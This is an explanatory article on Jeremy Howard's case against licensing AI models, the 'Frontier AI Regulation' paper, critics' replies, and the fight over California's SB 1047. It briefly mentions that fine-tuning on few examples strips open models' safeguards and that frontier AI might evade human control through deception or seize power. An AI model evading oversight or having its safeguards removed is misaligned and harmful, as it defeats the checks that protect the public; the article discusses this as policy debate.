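# Jeremy Howard's Case for Open AI Models and Its Critics in AI Safety

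## Howard's 2023 argument against licensing AI models

Jeremy Howard is an AI researcher, teacher and entrepreneur who has argued since 2023 that governments should not require developers to get a licence before training or releasing powerful AI models. Howard holds that licensing would leave the most powerful technology in the world with a few companies and officials, and that society would be safer if many people had it. Writers on AI safety have replied that nobody can recall a model once its developer has published it, and that criminals can download it as easily as anyone else. The dispute began with Howard's essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (10 July 2023), which answered a proposal for regulating advanced AI that 24 researchers published the same month.

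### Howard, fast.ai and Answer.AI

Howard was president and chief scientist of Kaggle, a platform for data science competitions, and founded the email company FastMail and the medical AI company Enlitic, according to fast.ai's *About* page. He also created ULMFiT, an early method for adapting a trained language model to new tasks. He and the mathematician Rachel Thomas started fast.ai, which offers free courses and software for deep learning, the technique behind current AI. Howard recalled in *A new old kind of R&D lab* (2023) that they had worried a tiny group would come to control and understand the technology. That post announced Answer.AI, which Howard and Eric Ries, the creator of the Lean Startup movement, founded in December 2023 with $10 million from the investor Decibel. Answer.AI builds practical products from existing models and does not try to build artificial general intelligence.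 In November 2024, fast.ai joined Answer.AI, as Howard announced in *A New Chapter for fast.ai* (2024).

### Open weights and restricted services

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine what it produces. A model has open weights if anyone may download them. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) uses the same definition. People who have the weights can run the model on their own machines and change it as they like.

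Many companies keep their weights private and sell a service instead. ChatGPT users type into a web page, and outside programmers send requests through an API, which lets one program call another. The company sees the requests and can refuse them or close an account. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that no one has this central control over an open-weight model, and that users can easily switch off any filters that come with it. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open, and describes a tension along the whole range between concentrating power and reducing risk.

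Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data. A researcher might fine-tune a general language model to detect propaganda by training it on labelled examples. The same procedure can remove a model's safeguards. Developers have tried to make open models resist such tampering, but fewer than 100 training examples can undo the protection, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*.

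For Howard, full access means being able to fine-tune a model freely, read its activations (the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer), and study and alter its weights directly. In July 2023, no major company published the weights of its commercial models, and customers could fine-tune only the older, weaker ones.

### The extinction statement of May 2023

Howard had written about the dangers of language models in early 2019, when OpenAI decided not to release the weights of GPT-2. He took up the question of extinction a few weeks before the essay. In May 2023, AI researchers and company leaders signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Howard replied on 30 May with the philosopher Seth Lazar and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really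 an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan 2023). They disputed the risk's rank among the world's problems, though they did not deny that a future system might wipe out humanity and allowed that the advances of 2023 had perhaps made this more likely. They argued that whatever a rogue AI might one day do, a "rogue human" with AI's help would be far more likely to do much earlier.

They also questioned whether the signatories thought the danger was near. They argued that company leaders who believed existing systems or their immediate successors could kill everyone should shut their data centres at once and hand everything to governments. Lazar and colleagues supposed that most signatories expected runaway AI to need a scientific advance nobody could yet foresee. In that case, they argued, inequality and the use of AI by power-hungry governments and unscrupulous companies deserved attention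 first. The three thought extreme risks should be part of the conversation without dominating it, and they endorsed taking precautions where possible.

The article already included the concern about power that Howard would develop in July. Lazar and colleagues wrote that the greatest risks in the history of technology have come from people who used their control of a technology to gather wealth and power. They argued that the industry leaders who signed the statement were best placed to do this, and that the regulations those leaders were asking for would strengthen their position.

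### The frontier regulation paper

Howard wrote his essay in response to a proposal by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), who were researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities and policy institutes. Their white paper, *Frontier AI Regulation*, covers "frontier" models, meaning highly capable general-purpose models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Examples of these abilities include helping a non-expert make a biological weapon, mounting catastrophic cyberattacks and evading human control through deception. The researchers did not think any model then in use had abilities this dangerous.

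"Frontier AI Regulation" gave three reasons why ordinary regulation of particular industries would not be enough. First, dangerous abilities can appear without warning, even after release. Second, safeguards on a released model can help, but hostile users have found ways around them in some cases. Third, models spread. In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within a week people had posted them on several websites. Using a trained model also costs far less than making one, so many more people could misuse a frontier model than could build it.

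The paper recommended that experts from inside and outside the companies help write safety standards. Under these standards, developers would assess each model for dangerous abilities, let external experts test it, and match the terms of its release to the risk they found. They would not release a model that posed severe risks they could not reduce. Regulators would need to see what companies were doing, through mandatory disclosure, audits and protection for whistleblowers. To make companies comply, governments could give a supervisory authority the power to impose penalties, or they could require a licence.

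Licensing was the strictest of these options. A licence might be required only for wide deployment, just as a drug company needs approval before selling a medicine, or for development too, since a model can be stolen before its release. Anderljung and colleagues reserved licensing for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches looked inadequate, and warned that applying it to the systems of 2023 could be excessive.

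"Frontier AI Regulation" said that publishing models could be "an important public good", since it lowers the cost of using AI and lets academics study large models and hold developers to account. For frontier models, however, the paper suggested it might be prudent to withhold dangerous capabilities until release had been shown to be safe. It compared this with the custom among security researchers of keeping a software flaw secret until the company has a fix ready.

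The paper's closing section listed ways the scheme could go wrong. Licensing might centralise power in the licensed companies, officials might abuse their authority, and regulators who relied on industry for expertise might end up serving its interests. As partial remedies, the paper suggested public support for wide access to low-risk AI and powers to act against market dominance.

Two of the paper's lead authors, Markus Anderljung and Jade Leung, gave Howard advance versions, and the published version acknowledges his feedback. Another author, Yo Shavit, helped him strengthen his criticism. Howard's essay grew out of a red-team review, in which a critic searches a plan for weaknesses. He broadened the essay after the European Parliament adopted a version of the EU's AI Act that also regulated how companies develop general-purpose models.

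### The argument of the Dislightenment essay

Howard considers two possible futures. In one, progress in AI levels off, and the proposed rules do limited harm by creating some needless regulation and perhaps giving a few companies too much influence over it. In the other, AI becomes the most powerful technology in history. The rules are meant for this second future, so Howard judges them by how they would work in it. The May article had questioned how urgent the extreme scenario was, but the essay grants that AI may become enormously powerful and argues that controlling its development would then make matters worse.

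1. Nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will do no harm. Howard likens such a model to a computer or a pen. No manufacturer can build a computer on which it is impossible to write a blackmail threat. An open model trained in exactly the same way as an approved commercial one could never carry the same assurance, because anybody could fine-tune it for another purpose.

2. A regulator who insists on a guarantee must therefore deny people direct access to the model. The public gets a narrow service that the company controls, as ChatGPT is for the model GPT-4. Only people inside a few organisations can use the full version.

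3. Those with full access gain a growing advantage. They can use a strong model to produce better training data and better designs for the next one, so they improve faster than their rivals. Their services bring in more customers, whose use supplies more data. A company whose secret model stood between people and most of their information could influence what they believed and censor what it liked. It would also know far more than the government that was supposed to restrain it. Licensing adds a further concentration of power, since the board that grants the licences decides who may build the technology and could itself become the most powerful group in the world.

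4. People who want power will seek, buy or steal that access. Weights are only numbers, and a thief can copy them at almost no cost after bribing, blackmailing or deceiving an employee. Large companies and most governments could train a model of their own, at a price that Howard put at about $100 million. Others would work their way into senior posts at the companies that hold the models or the agencies that oversee them. The technology would end up with the rich and the unscrupulous, while everyone who kept to the rules went without. Howard expects so large a gap in power to lead to violence or to the subjection of whole societies, as he says such gaps have done in the past.

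5. Wide access lets the well-meaning majority defend itself. Some people would use open models to do harm, but most would use them to create and to protect. Specialists in computer security and biological weapons could study threats with the best AI available and share their work with everyone. Howard's main precedent is open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. Sceptics once thought the idea crazy, and much of the internet now runs on it. He also borrows a principle from computer security, that a system which depends on secrecy for its safety is a weak one.

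The paper named centralisation as a possible side effect. Howard objected that it did not address the gap between people who have a full model and people who are only allowed to use a service built on it. He thought this gap would be unsustainable if AI became powerful enough.

The word "Dislightenment" refers to the eighteenth-century Enlightenment. Howard says that for most of history, societies sought safety by restricting education and power to an elite. Enlightenment thinkers took the risk of asking what would happen if everyone went to school or had the vote, and he thinks the results proved them right. He wants people to ask the same question about full access to AI. Opponents of the Enlightenment held that ordinary people were too wicked to be free, and Howard sees a similar distrust in the wish to keep powerful models from the public.

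Howard writes that open source is "not a silver bullet" and still needs care, cooperation and deep study. He thinks developers should consider ethics while they build a model, but he would not legally require them to prove it safe at that stage. When he was writing, he ranked the best open models level with the cheaper, second-tier commercial models and below GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude.

### Limits on computing power

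Training a frontier model takes a great deal of computing power, which regulators can measure. Anderljung and colleagues discussed a threshold of 10^26 arithmetic operations as one simple way to decide which models to cover. Howard argues that governments could not enforce limits of this kind. The graphics chips that train AI models also run computer games, and in 2023, he says, more of the world's computing capacity was used for games than for AI. Thousands of people who own these chips could install a small program and train a model together over the internet. Volunteers had already pooled their computers this way to study proteins (Folding@Home) and to search for extraterrestrial signals (SETI@Home). Howard concedes that a large enough campaign would be difficult to organise.

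To stop it, a government would have to monitor personal computers. Shavit had proposed building monitoring into AI chips, but had also written that complete enforcement would mean policing citizens' own machines, which he called highly unacceptable on ethical grounds. Howard replies that nothing less would work, because people would buy chips from any manufacturer that left the monitoring out. He also cites Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk whose proposal for airstrikes on unauthorised data centres had shocked many readers. In Howard's view, bombing data centres and monitoring all computers are the only ways to secure the compliance that the frontier regulation paper calls for.

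The paper treated the question as open. It acknowledged that its scheme relied partly on training remaining expensive, and that if millions of people became able to create frontier models, governments might do better to regulate how people use them and to build defences.

### Howard's alternatives

Howard argues that governments should regulate how people use AI. He describes a model as a mathematical function that turns one set of numbers into another and can't hurt anyone until someone connects it to something. He therefore thinks the law should hold people responsible for harmful uses, and hold the maker of a general-purpose tool responsible only if the maker was negligent or clearly contributed to the harm. Anderljung and colleagues had argued that models need testing before deployment because their abilities are hard to predict. Howard calls this a non sequitur because developing a model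 harms no one if no one uses it. He supports the part of the EU's AI Act that places duties on high-risk applications, such as those in medicine, but fears that the Act's rules for general-purpose models could effectively ban open ones.

He also favours disclosure. Developers could publish how they built a model and what data they used, much as food companies print nutrition labels. Anyone planning to connect an AI system to sensitive infrastructure would have to declare it, and some connections would first have to pass safety checks and an audit.

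Howard also proposes protecting the infrastructure itself. If a benchtop DNA printer could produce a dangerous pathogen, governments should secure DNA printers. He admits this would be a big job, but a smaller and less intrusive one than restricting every computer in the world. He expects AI to help find the weak points, reasoning that an AI unable to identify a vulnerable facility could not exploit it either. Anderljung and colleagues also wanted DNA synthesis companies to screen their orders for worrying sequences and welcomed work on such defences, but in addition to regulating the models.

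They differed most plainly over timing. The frontier regulation paper concluded that uncertainty about the best rules should not delay immediate action, while Howard thinks perhaps it should. He cites a forecast by Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders that put the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043 below 1 per cent, and infers that society has time to learn how the technology behaves and how people respond to it. He adds that a badly designed rule can last for decades once somebody profits from it. His example is leaded petrol, which solved a real engineering problem and stayed on sale until legislators intervened, even though its inventor had suffered from lead poisoning.

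## Replies to the essay, 2023 to 2025

In the summer of 2023, Howard debated two of the frontier regulation paper's lead authors, Markus Anderljung and Cullen O'Keefe, at an online seminar on the paper held by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Anderljung was GovAI's head of policy, and O'Keefe was a governance researcher at OpenAI. According to GovAI's *Webinar*, the two briefly summarized the paper, Howard and Irene Solaiman commented, and a discussion followed. Solaiman was policy director at Hugging Face, which hosts open models for download. GovAI called the choice of whether and how to regulate frontier models high-stakes and directed viewers to Howard's essay.

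### Cotra's four reasons

Licensing would do more good than harm only if dangerous models were likely. In July 2023 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave four reasons to think that progress in language models might soon pose extreme risks: it was unpredictable, it was fast and could become faster, nobody understood how the models worked inside, and there was no clear limit to how powerful they could become.

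Howard replied that all of this appeared to have been true of machine learning since the 1960s, and asked what had changed. Cotra answered that researchers had once been able to point to large gaps between human and machine abilities, which was reassuring. Howard said this hadn't changed either, that people had always claimed the breakthrough was close, and that there were still barriers.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, thought Cotra's conclusion was correct but found the answer unsatisfying. He did not side with Howard, however, and in the same issue he called open source an especially dangerous way to develop AI. He also asked readers to stay off Threads, Meta's new social network, because Meta would train models on their posts and then publish the weights.

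Howard's question identified a weakness in Cotra's argument. Her four reasons explain why nobody could rule out a dangerous model, but a field can be unpredictable and poorly understood for sixty years while its products stay harmless. To show that the danger was near, Cotra also had to claim that machines were catching up with people.

Howard came close to granting that claim later in 2023. In *The End of Finetuning*, an episode of the Latent Space podcast, he recalled a 2014 talk in which he had predicted that computers might be better than most people at most tasks within five years. He now thought this "might be almost true now for non-physical tasks", so progress had taken about twice as long as he expected. Howard could accept this and still reject Cotra's conclusion, since he thinks powerful AI is most dangerous when few people have it. But his estimate weakens his reply that nothing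 had changed.

### O'Keefe's criticism and JWS's defence

O'Keefe returned to the essay in 2025, in an online discussion of a talk by the AI researcher Richard Ngo. Ngo had given the talk in 2024 and published the transcript on 27 March 2025. In it, he warned that the AI safety movement could do great harm by accident, for example by centralising control over AI. A commenter called JWS said in the discussion that safety advocates had failed to appreciate open-source supporters' worries about power and had needlessly made enemies of them. JWS used Howard to represent those supporters.

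O'Keefe disagreed, saying the frontier regulation paper had acknowledged each of Howard's major points in its discussion of how the scheme could go wrong. He also thought Howard had made the debate more heated by comparing the authors to opponents of the Enlightenment and to an "elite panic", in which people in authority overreact because they distrust the public.

O'Keefe then defended the authors' record. His first major publication in the field, which another lead author of the frontier regulation paper had worked on with him, was about the risk that advanced AI would centralise power too much. Several of their co-authors had written about the same danger, which O'Keefe called a central worry of AI governance research since the field's first research agenda. He argued that Howard's anger would make sense if the authors did not care how power was distributed, but that they did.

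JWS replied that Howard saw centralisation as the main question for frontier regulation, so a passage near the end of a long paper would not satisfy him. After skimming the recording of the 2023 seminar, JWS felt far more sympathy for Howard than at the time. JWS now found O'Keefe's and Anderljung's rebuttals unconvincing, but held this opinion "very lightly". O'Keefe answered that Howard had joined the seminar ten to twenty minutes late, perhaps for a good reason, and missed much of the authors' presentation.

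O'Keefe conceded that the paper should have said more about centralisation, but he did not accept that the omission justified hostility. He thought that Howard was morally outraged by the idea of licensing AI development and that politer drafting would have made no difference. He still thought the essay and the debate it started had done good overall by making people think more clearly about the trade-offs, and said he often cited it for that reason.

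The authors' earlier publications are good evidence that they took the danger of concentrated power seriously. They are weaker evidence about the proposal, because people who worry about this danger can still design a scheme that increases it. The paper named that risk and offered partial remedies, but Howard wanted to know whether those remedies would still work if AI became the most powerful technology in the world.

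JWS and O'Keefe also read the essay differently. JWS thought Howard was describing the flaws of earlier attempts to keep power from the public, without directly comparing the frontier regulation paper to them. O'Keefe pointed to Howard's warning in the abstract that licensing and surveillance proposals could undo the social gains of the Enlightenment, and to his claim about bombing data centres and monitoring all computers, which names the paper. O'Keefe added three exclamation marks when he quoted that claim.

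O'Keefe was right that the paper Howard criticized proposed neither bombing nor universal surveillance. Howard inferred these measures from his own argument that people could pool ordinary graphics chips to train a model in secret. That argument applies to a rule that must bind everyone who owns such a chip. Anderljung and colleagues were trying to regulate the few companies that could afford to train a frontier model, and they accepted that governments might need another approach if millions of people could do it. Howard identified a way the scheme might eventually fail, but he wrote as though it already included the extreme measures.

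### The atom-bomb question

O'Keefe's main objection concerned an exchange in the seminar. Howard's essay compares access to AI with education and the vote, and he was asked whether he would still want to release an AI system openly if it turned out to be more like an atomic bomb than like voting. According to O'Keefe, Howard answered that AI is not like an atomic bomb.

O'Keefe thought this belief was perfectly reasonable but did not answer the question. He objected that Howard had neither said what the right policy would be if the belief was wrong nor acknowledged that people reasonably disagree about which comparison will fit a future system. O'Keefe agreed that society should generally favour open source, but he thought Howard had become attached to one method of spreading power without considering when it stops being justified.

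O'Keefe was recalling an opponent's answer nearly two years later. Howard has explained elsewhere why he rejects the comparison. In 2024 he and Eric Ries, his co-founder at Answer.AI, discussed AI regulation on a podcast run by the investment firm Redpoint. According to a machine-written summary of the video on the website TubeGraph, Howard called AI models a "dual use technology" and likened them to a pen, a calculator and the internet. He repeated the essay's argument that nobody can ensure the safety of the raw model. He gave California's SB 1047, then before the state legislature, as an example of a law that tried to do so.

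An atom bomb differs from a pen because owning a bomb does not help anybody stop an explosion. Howard's case for wide access depends on the same model being useful to people who develop vaccines and people who repair software. But a technology's helpful and harmful uses need not be equally strong. O'Keefe asks about a system that is no longer useful to these people, or whose harmful uses are so much easier that the helpful ones come too late.

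Another participant in the 2025 discussion explained why the comparison with voting might fail. One ballot changes very little, and voters and educated citizens can do large things only with the cooperation of many others, who can refuse. A sufficiently powerful AI could remove the need for cooperation by doing the work of a whole economy for one owner. Even a weaker system might help an ordinary person make a biological weapon. On this view, the power that the Enlightenment spread was safe partly because nobody could use much of it alone.

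Howard could still reply that secrecy might not keep a bomb-like system away from dangerous people. His essay argues that they would steal the weights or take over the institutions that hold them. Restriction would then keep the technology from the public but not from the worst users. Answering O'Keefe's question therefore also requires asking how well a government or company could guard such a system. That may depend on whether only a state could steal the model or any determined criminal could obtain it.

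### Attackers and defenders

At the end of the Latent Space interview, Howard extended the essay's historical argument to writing and the printing press. He sided with those who think humanity "on net is a marvellous species" and expected ordinary people with access to AI to make everyone safer.

Howard's claim is about people on average, but some kinds of harm depend on the exceptions. Suppose that 100 people try to use an open model to cause a catastrophe, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of succeeding. The chance that all of them fail is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore about 63 per cent, however many other people use the model well.

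Suppose those millions build better defences. They screen DNA orders, develop vaccines faster and fix faulty software, until each attacker has only a 0.01 per cent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds then falls to about 1 per cent. Howard's argument can therefore hold even when attackers are rare and determined, if the defences improve enough.

How much is enough depends on what would have happened without open release. Suppose five attackers would have obtained a restricted model by theft or deception. The table compares the cases. All numbers are invented to illustrate the argument.

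| Access to the model | Attackers | Chance of success for each | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Restricted | 5 | 1% | 5% |
| Open, no better defences | 100 | 1% | 63% |
| Open, moderately better defences | 100 | 0.1% | 10% |
| Open, much better defences | 100 | 0.01% | 1% |

When each attacker's chance of success is small, the total risk is roughly that chance multiplied by the number of attackers. Open release in this example produces twenty times as many attackers as restriction, so it reduces the risk only if it makes each attack more than twenty times less likely to succeed. The calculation would change if the attackers all used the same method, because they would then tend to succeed or fail together. It also assumes that the defences are ready when the attackers get the model, which is unlikely if defenders receive it on the same day.

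Howard and his critics disagree mostly about which figures belong in the third column. On the Redpoint podcast, he argued that keeping models secret would itself weaken defence. According to TubeGraph's summary, he warned that a restricted model would become a "jealously guarded secret" of large companies and states, which independent researchers could not study and others could not use to improve cybersecurity or develop vaccines. In the example, restriction might leave each of the five attackers with more than a 1 per cent chance.

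Biology is the hardest case for Howard's argument. Ngo thinks society should start with a strong presumption in favour of open source, but he expects attack to outpace defence in the long run as AI speeds up science and new weapons of mass destruction appear. Engineers can strengthen computer systems and power stations, but human bodies stay much the same and are easy to harm. Ngo was more worried about governments than terrorists, and gave the example of North Korea becoming able to kill billions of people. Such a government might also be able to steal a restricted model, so this danger supports a ban on open release less than it first appears to.

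Ries defended openness differently on the podcast, arguing that many useful applications do not need anything close to artificial general intelligence. He called smaller models that developers have properly fine-tuned for a task "safer by definition". If companies can get only frontier models, they will use them even where a modest model would have been enough. This is a good reason to protect small open models, but a weaker one for releasing the most powerful models, which Anderljung and colleagues wanted to regulate. Howard's case also depends on releasing those powerful models, because he wants defenders to have the best AI available.

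### Open weights and unequal computing power

Howard says that licensing would divide society into people with full access to AI and people without it. Open weights remove the legal and technical barrier between the two groups, but they do not supply the chips needed to run the models. A Latent Space host raised this problem indirectly, saying that graphics chips were becoming more concentrated and asking what someone outside OpenAI or Anthropic could usefully do.

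Howard answered that people could make better use of small resources. He thought researchers understood little about how to train language models well, because companies had been busy building whatever already worked, and he expected large savings in time and memory. He had recently trained a base model to write database queries, using a single graphics chip for 15 minutes. People who had worked menial jobs a year earlier were now training language models with the help of AI coding tools. He said he had always disliked building things that need many large computers, because most people don't have them.

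These examples show that open weights give people with little money real abilities, such as inspecting and changing a model. They don't show that these people would have power comparable to that of large companies. If a company owns 100,000 chips and a university owns ten, the company can run 10,000 times as many copies of the same model. If AI systems can do research, write software or influence opinion, the number of copies matters as much as access to the weights. The company can also use its chips to train a better model, and may not publish it.

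Howard argues that people with full access to a strong model will use it to build a stronger one and so pull further ahead. Publishing the first model would let others study it, but they would still need computing power to build the second, which weakens this step of his argument. Pooled home computers would help close the gap if volunteers could organise a large enough effort.

O'Keefe's point in the 2025 discussion that open release is only one method of distributing power applies here, though he did not mention chips. Governments could also pay for public computing facilities or act against dominant companies, and neither would require releasing every model. Howard can fairly answer that these measures would not give the public the same independence. Someone who has the weights can keep using the model after a company closes their account or a government cancels a programme.

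Commenters elsewhere in the same discussion disagreed about whether an image generator OpenAI had just released had decentralised power. The generator could imitate the drawings of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company, and one commenter argued that it had, because anyone could now make such pictures. Another replied that some of the studio's control over its style had passed to OpenAI, which could withdraw the service whenever it liked. A third pointed out that the most popular image models had open weights. OpenAI's service had given the public a new ability but no control over it, which is the distinction Howard draws between a product and a model.

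### Safety writers who opposed a ban

Some people who took extinction risk seriously also feared the effects of restricting open models. The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn gave several reasons to fear a ban, and counted as a ban any rule that made developers liable for every harm their model caused. One was that if the greatest danger comes from rich companies training frontier models, shutting down their open competitors gives those companies more money.

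1a3orn also expected open development to produce a better understanding of AI. Researchers who can read and alter a model's weights have an incentive to turn today's crude methods for steering its internal activity into reliable tools for finding faults, while those who can only use a closed service learn to adjust their requests until something works. 1a3orn thought this difference in habits could have a very large effect over many years. Open projects also tended to build specialised models, most of them harmless and some useful for making society less fragile.

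These arguments reach Howard's conclusion, but he begins with the danger of a powerful few, while 1a3orn mainly asked which policy made extinction less likely. 1a3orn also acknowledged drawbacks of open models, including the difficulty of pausing development if AI began to improve itself rapidly and the risks of having many powerful systems in competition. In 1a3orn's view, regulation also carried risks, such as a surveillance state.

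Ngo's talk made a similar case from inside the movement, arguing that blocking open source might hold back research into how models work, and that centralised control of AI might make it easier for an AI to seize power. Ngo had already warned in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* that people who respond to every setback by seeking more control tend to cause further setbacks. One commenter on the talk agreed that safety advocates had started the fight over open source too early, but thought they might still have to restrict it if open models could greatly help people make biological weapons.

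Ngo also proposed a compromise in which open models would ideally stay a year or two behind the best closed ones, so that society had time to find the main dangers and prepare for them. Ngo believed that this was roughly the case already and saw no need to change it. If open models seemed likely to catch up, governments could require a waiting period before developers published the weights, during which defenders would use the model, perhaps through an API. Ngo wanted its length fixed in advance, because officials and special interests could otherwise keep extending it.

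## The dispute over California's SB 1047, 2024 to 2026

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced SB 1047, a bill to make developers of the largest AI models guard against catastrophes. Most of these developers have their headquarters in California, so a state law would have covered much of the world's frontier AI. One of the bill's three sponsors was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of the group that had published the extinction statement of May 2023.

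The bill would have required developers to test their own models and report the results, but they would not have needed a licence or official approval to release a model. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Howard argued that nobody could meet this condition for an open model, so the bill would in effect ban open models.

### What the bill required

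The bill applied to "covered models". The spring version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined these as models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and any others likely to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that much computation. The most advanced models of the time had used roughly a tenth as much computing power, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024).

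Legislators were concerned with "critical harms": mass casualties from a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon; at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; damage on that scale by an AI acting autonomously in ways that would be crimes if a person did them; and other harms of comparable severity.

Before training a covered model, a developer could claim a "limited duty exemption" from most of the rules. To do so, it had to reasonably rule out that the model would be able to enable a critical harm, or come close to being able to, even after others modified it. A developer without an exemption had to protect the weights from theft, be able to shut the model down, follow official guidance and write a safety protocol. It also had to certify compliance every year, under penalty of perjury, to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division.

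Wiener and the Assembly's committees changed the bill repeatedly before both houses passed it at the end of August. The table compares the spring version with the one that passed.

| Provision | Spring 2024 | Final text, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Covered model | More than 10^26 operations, or similar expected performance | More than 10^26 operations and a computing cost above $100 million |
| Limited duty exemption | Available | Abolished |
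| Standard of safety | Reasonably exclude a dangerous capability, or adopt safeguards | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harms |
| Fine-tuned copy | Always the original developer's responsibility | The fine-tuner's responsibility above 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million |
| Shutdown | Copies in a person's custody, control or possession | Copies the developer controls |
| Official guidance | Developers must implement it | Developers must consider it |

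Lawmakers dropped the exemption because developers had to claim it before the model existed. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, and the Assembly Committee agreed that it was confusing. The committee also thought that all models above the threshold should face at least a basic risk assessment. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, a supporter's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that removing the exemption made the bill more costly without making anyone safer.

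The final text made the penalties milder and removed the threat of perjury charges. In the committee's June version, a developer could be fined up to 10 per cent of what it had spent on developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation, and up to 30 per cent for later ones. The final text based these percentages on the cost of computing power alone. It also limited the fines to violations that caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. The state's attorney general could still ask a court to stop a violation before any harm occurred.

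### A fine-tuned model under both texts

Suppose a large company spends $150 million on computing to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, then publishes the weights. A small firm spends $50,000 fine-tuning the model to find faults in industrial software, and publishes its version too. A criminal then uses the small firm's version to attack a power grid, causing $600 million in damage.

Under the spring text, the small firm had no obligations because its product was a "derivative model". Mowshowitz explained in *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047* that all the requirements fell on the original developer. The large company therefore had to put reasonable safeguards in place before release to stop people from using the model or a derivative of it to cause critical harm. The bill added nothing to the existing laws that the criminal had broken.

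The small firm had no duties under the final text either, since it had spent far less than $10 million on fine-tuning. The large company had to test whether its model could "materially enable" a critical harm, consider how later modifications might change the result, and take reasonable care to prevent the harm. If it had done all this, it had not broken the law, even though the attack took place. If it had been careless, the attorney general could seek a fine of up to $15 million and damages. The company would not be responsible if the model had only supplied information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

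The final text contained an apparent drafting error. Its definition of a derivative included fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million, so the small firm's cheap version did not fit that part of the definition. This probably would not have freed the large company from responsibility, because it still had to plan for modifications and a court could find that its original model had materially enabled the attack.

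In neither version did the large company have to shut down the criminal's copy, which it could not have done anyway.

### Howard's April submission and Mowshowitz's reply

Howard sent the bill's authors a personal comment, *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*, on 29 April 2024. He called the bill's intention commendable but argued that it would make AI less safe, because fewer outside experts would be able to look for faults in models and society would depend on a few large companies whose failures could affect everyone.

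Howard thought the bill's definition of a covered model was so broad that it could criminalise well-meaning developers of low-risk models. He repeated that the maker of a general-purpose tool can't rule out misuse, and added that if makers were liable for misuse, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams could afford to create such tools. He argued that fees, audits and legal costs would keep small companies out, and that the fear of penalties would discourage research. As in 2023, he wanted legislators to regulate uses of AI in areas such as healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure.

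Mowshowitz named Howard in the Q&A and answered his objections one at a time. He thought the definition probably covered none of the models then available and certainly no open ones, although Meta's forthcoming Llama 3 400B might qualify. He considered good intentions irrelevant because developers have to be judged under a law by whether they meet its requirements. He also denied that the bill created broad liability. Only the attorney general could sue under it, and a developer who had made a good-faith attempt at reasonable precautions had a complete defence.

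Mowshowitz was right that Howard had exaggerated the immediate burden on small companies. Mowshowitz estimated that training with 10^26 operations would cost between tens and hundreds of millions of dollars. Researchers who studied or adapted someone else's model had no duties under the bill, and he was willing to waive the fees for small businesses. But Howard's worry had some basis because of the performance test in the spring text. As training became cheaper, smaller companies might build models as capable as the best of 2024, and Mowshowitz acknowledged that the rules might apply to many more developers by 2027.

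They disagreed more deeply about open weights. Mowshowitz argued that the bill imposed the same duties on everyone, and that open developers might find them harder to meet because they could not stop people from using a dangerous capability once it was published. He advised developers to assess a model as if a malicious user had already removed its safeguards. He believed that the leading models of spring 2024 would pass even this test, and he expected the bill to restrict open releases only when models became much more dangerous.

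Mowshowitz called Howard's alternative of regulating uses unworkable. He argued against unrestricted release on the grounds that once a dangerous capability was on the internet, governments could either punish people after a disaster or watch everyone closely enough to prevent one. In 2023, Howard had also cited the threat of surveillance, as a reason to oppose limits on training.

### Other replies and the flaws that supporters conceded

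Several replies not addressed to Howard answered the same objections. In *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation* (2024), Mowshowitz condensed his Q&A for the magazine Asterisk and responded to Dean Ball, a policy researcher who had said that the bill would effectively outlaw new open-source models. Mowshowitz pointed out that the shutdown rule covered only copies the developer controlled, whereas critics had read it as applying to every copy in the world. He thought this was, if anything, too generous to open models, because nobody could recall one in an emergency.

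The blogger Scott Alexander wrote in *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* that he was sceptical at first, after reading on Twitter that the bill would ban open-source AI or even all AI. Mowshowitz's account persuaded him that it was "actually a pretty good bill". His change of mind shows that the criticism had misled some readers, but he relied on Mowshowitz's reading and added no evidence of his own about the bill's text.

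In *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz*, Ball defended his reading of the definition of a covered model. He denied that he opposed AI regulation in general, and said he favoured reporting requirements for frontier models.

In the Asterisk article, Mowshowitz conceded that the bill had two serious drafting flaws. The first was that a model still counted as a derivative however much extra training it received, so somebody could spend a fortune making a weak open model dangerous and leave the original developer responsible. He proposed that responsibility pass to the new developer once it had used 25 per cent of the original computing power or 10^26 operations, whichever was lower.

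The second concerned the comparison used to decide whether a model was dangerous. Under the spring text, the test was whether a harm would be much harder to cause without access to any covered model. Once everyone used such models for ordinary work, almost any complex crime might be harder without them. Mowshowitz proposed comparing a new model with covered models that developers had already shown to be safe.

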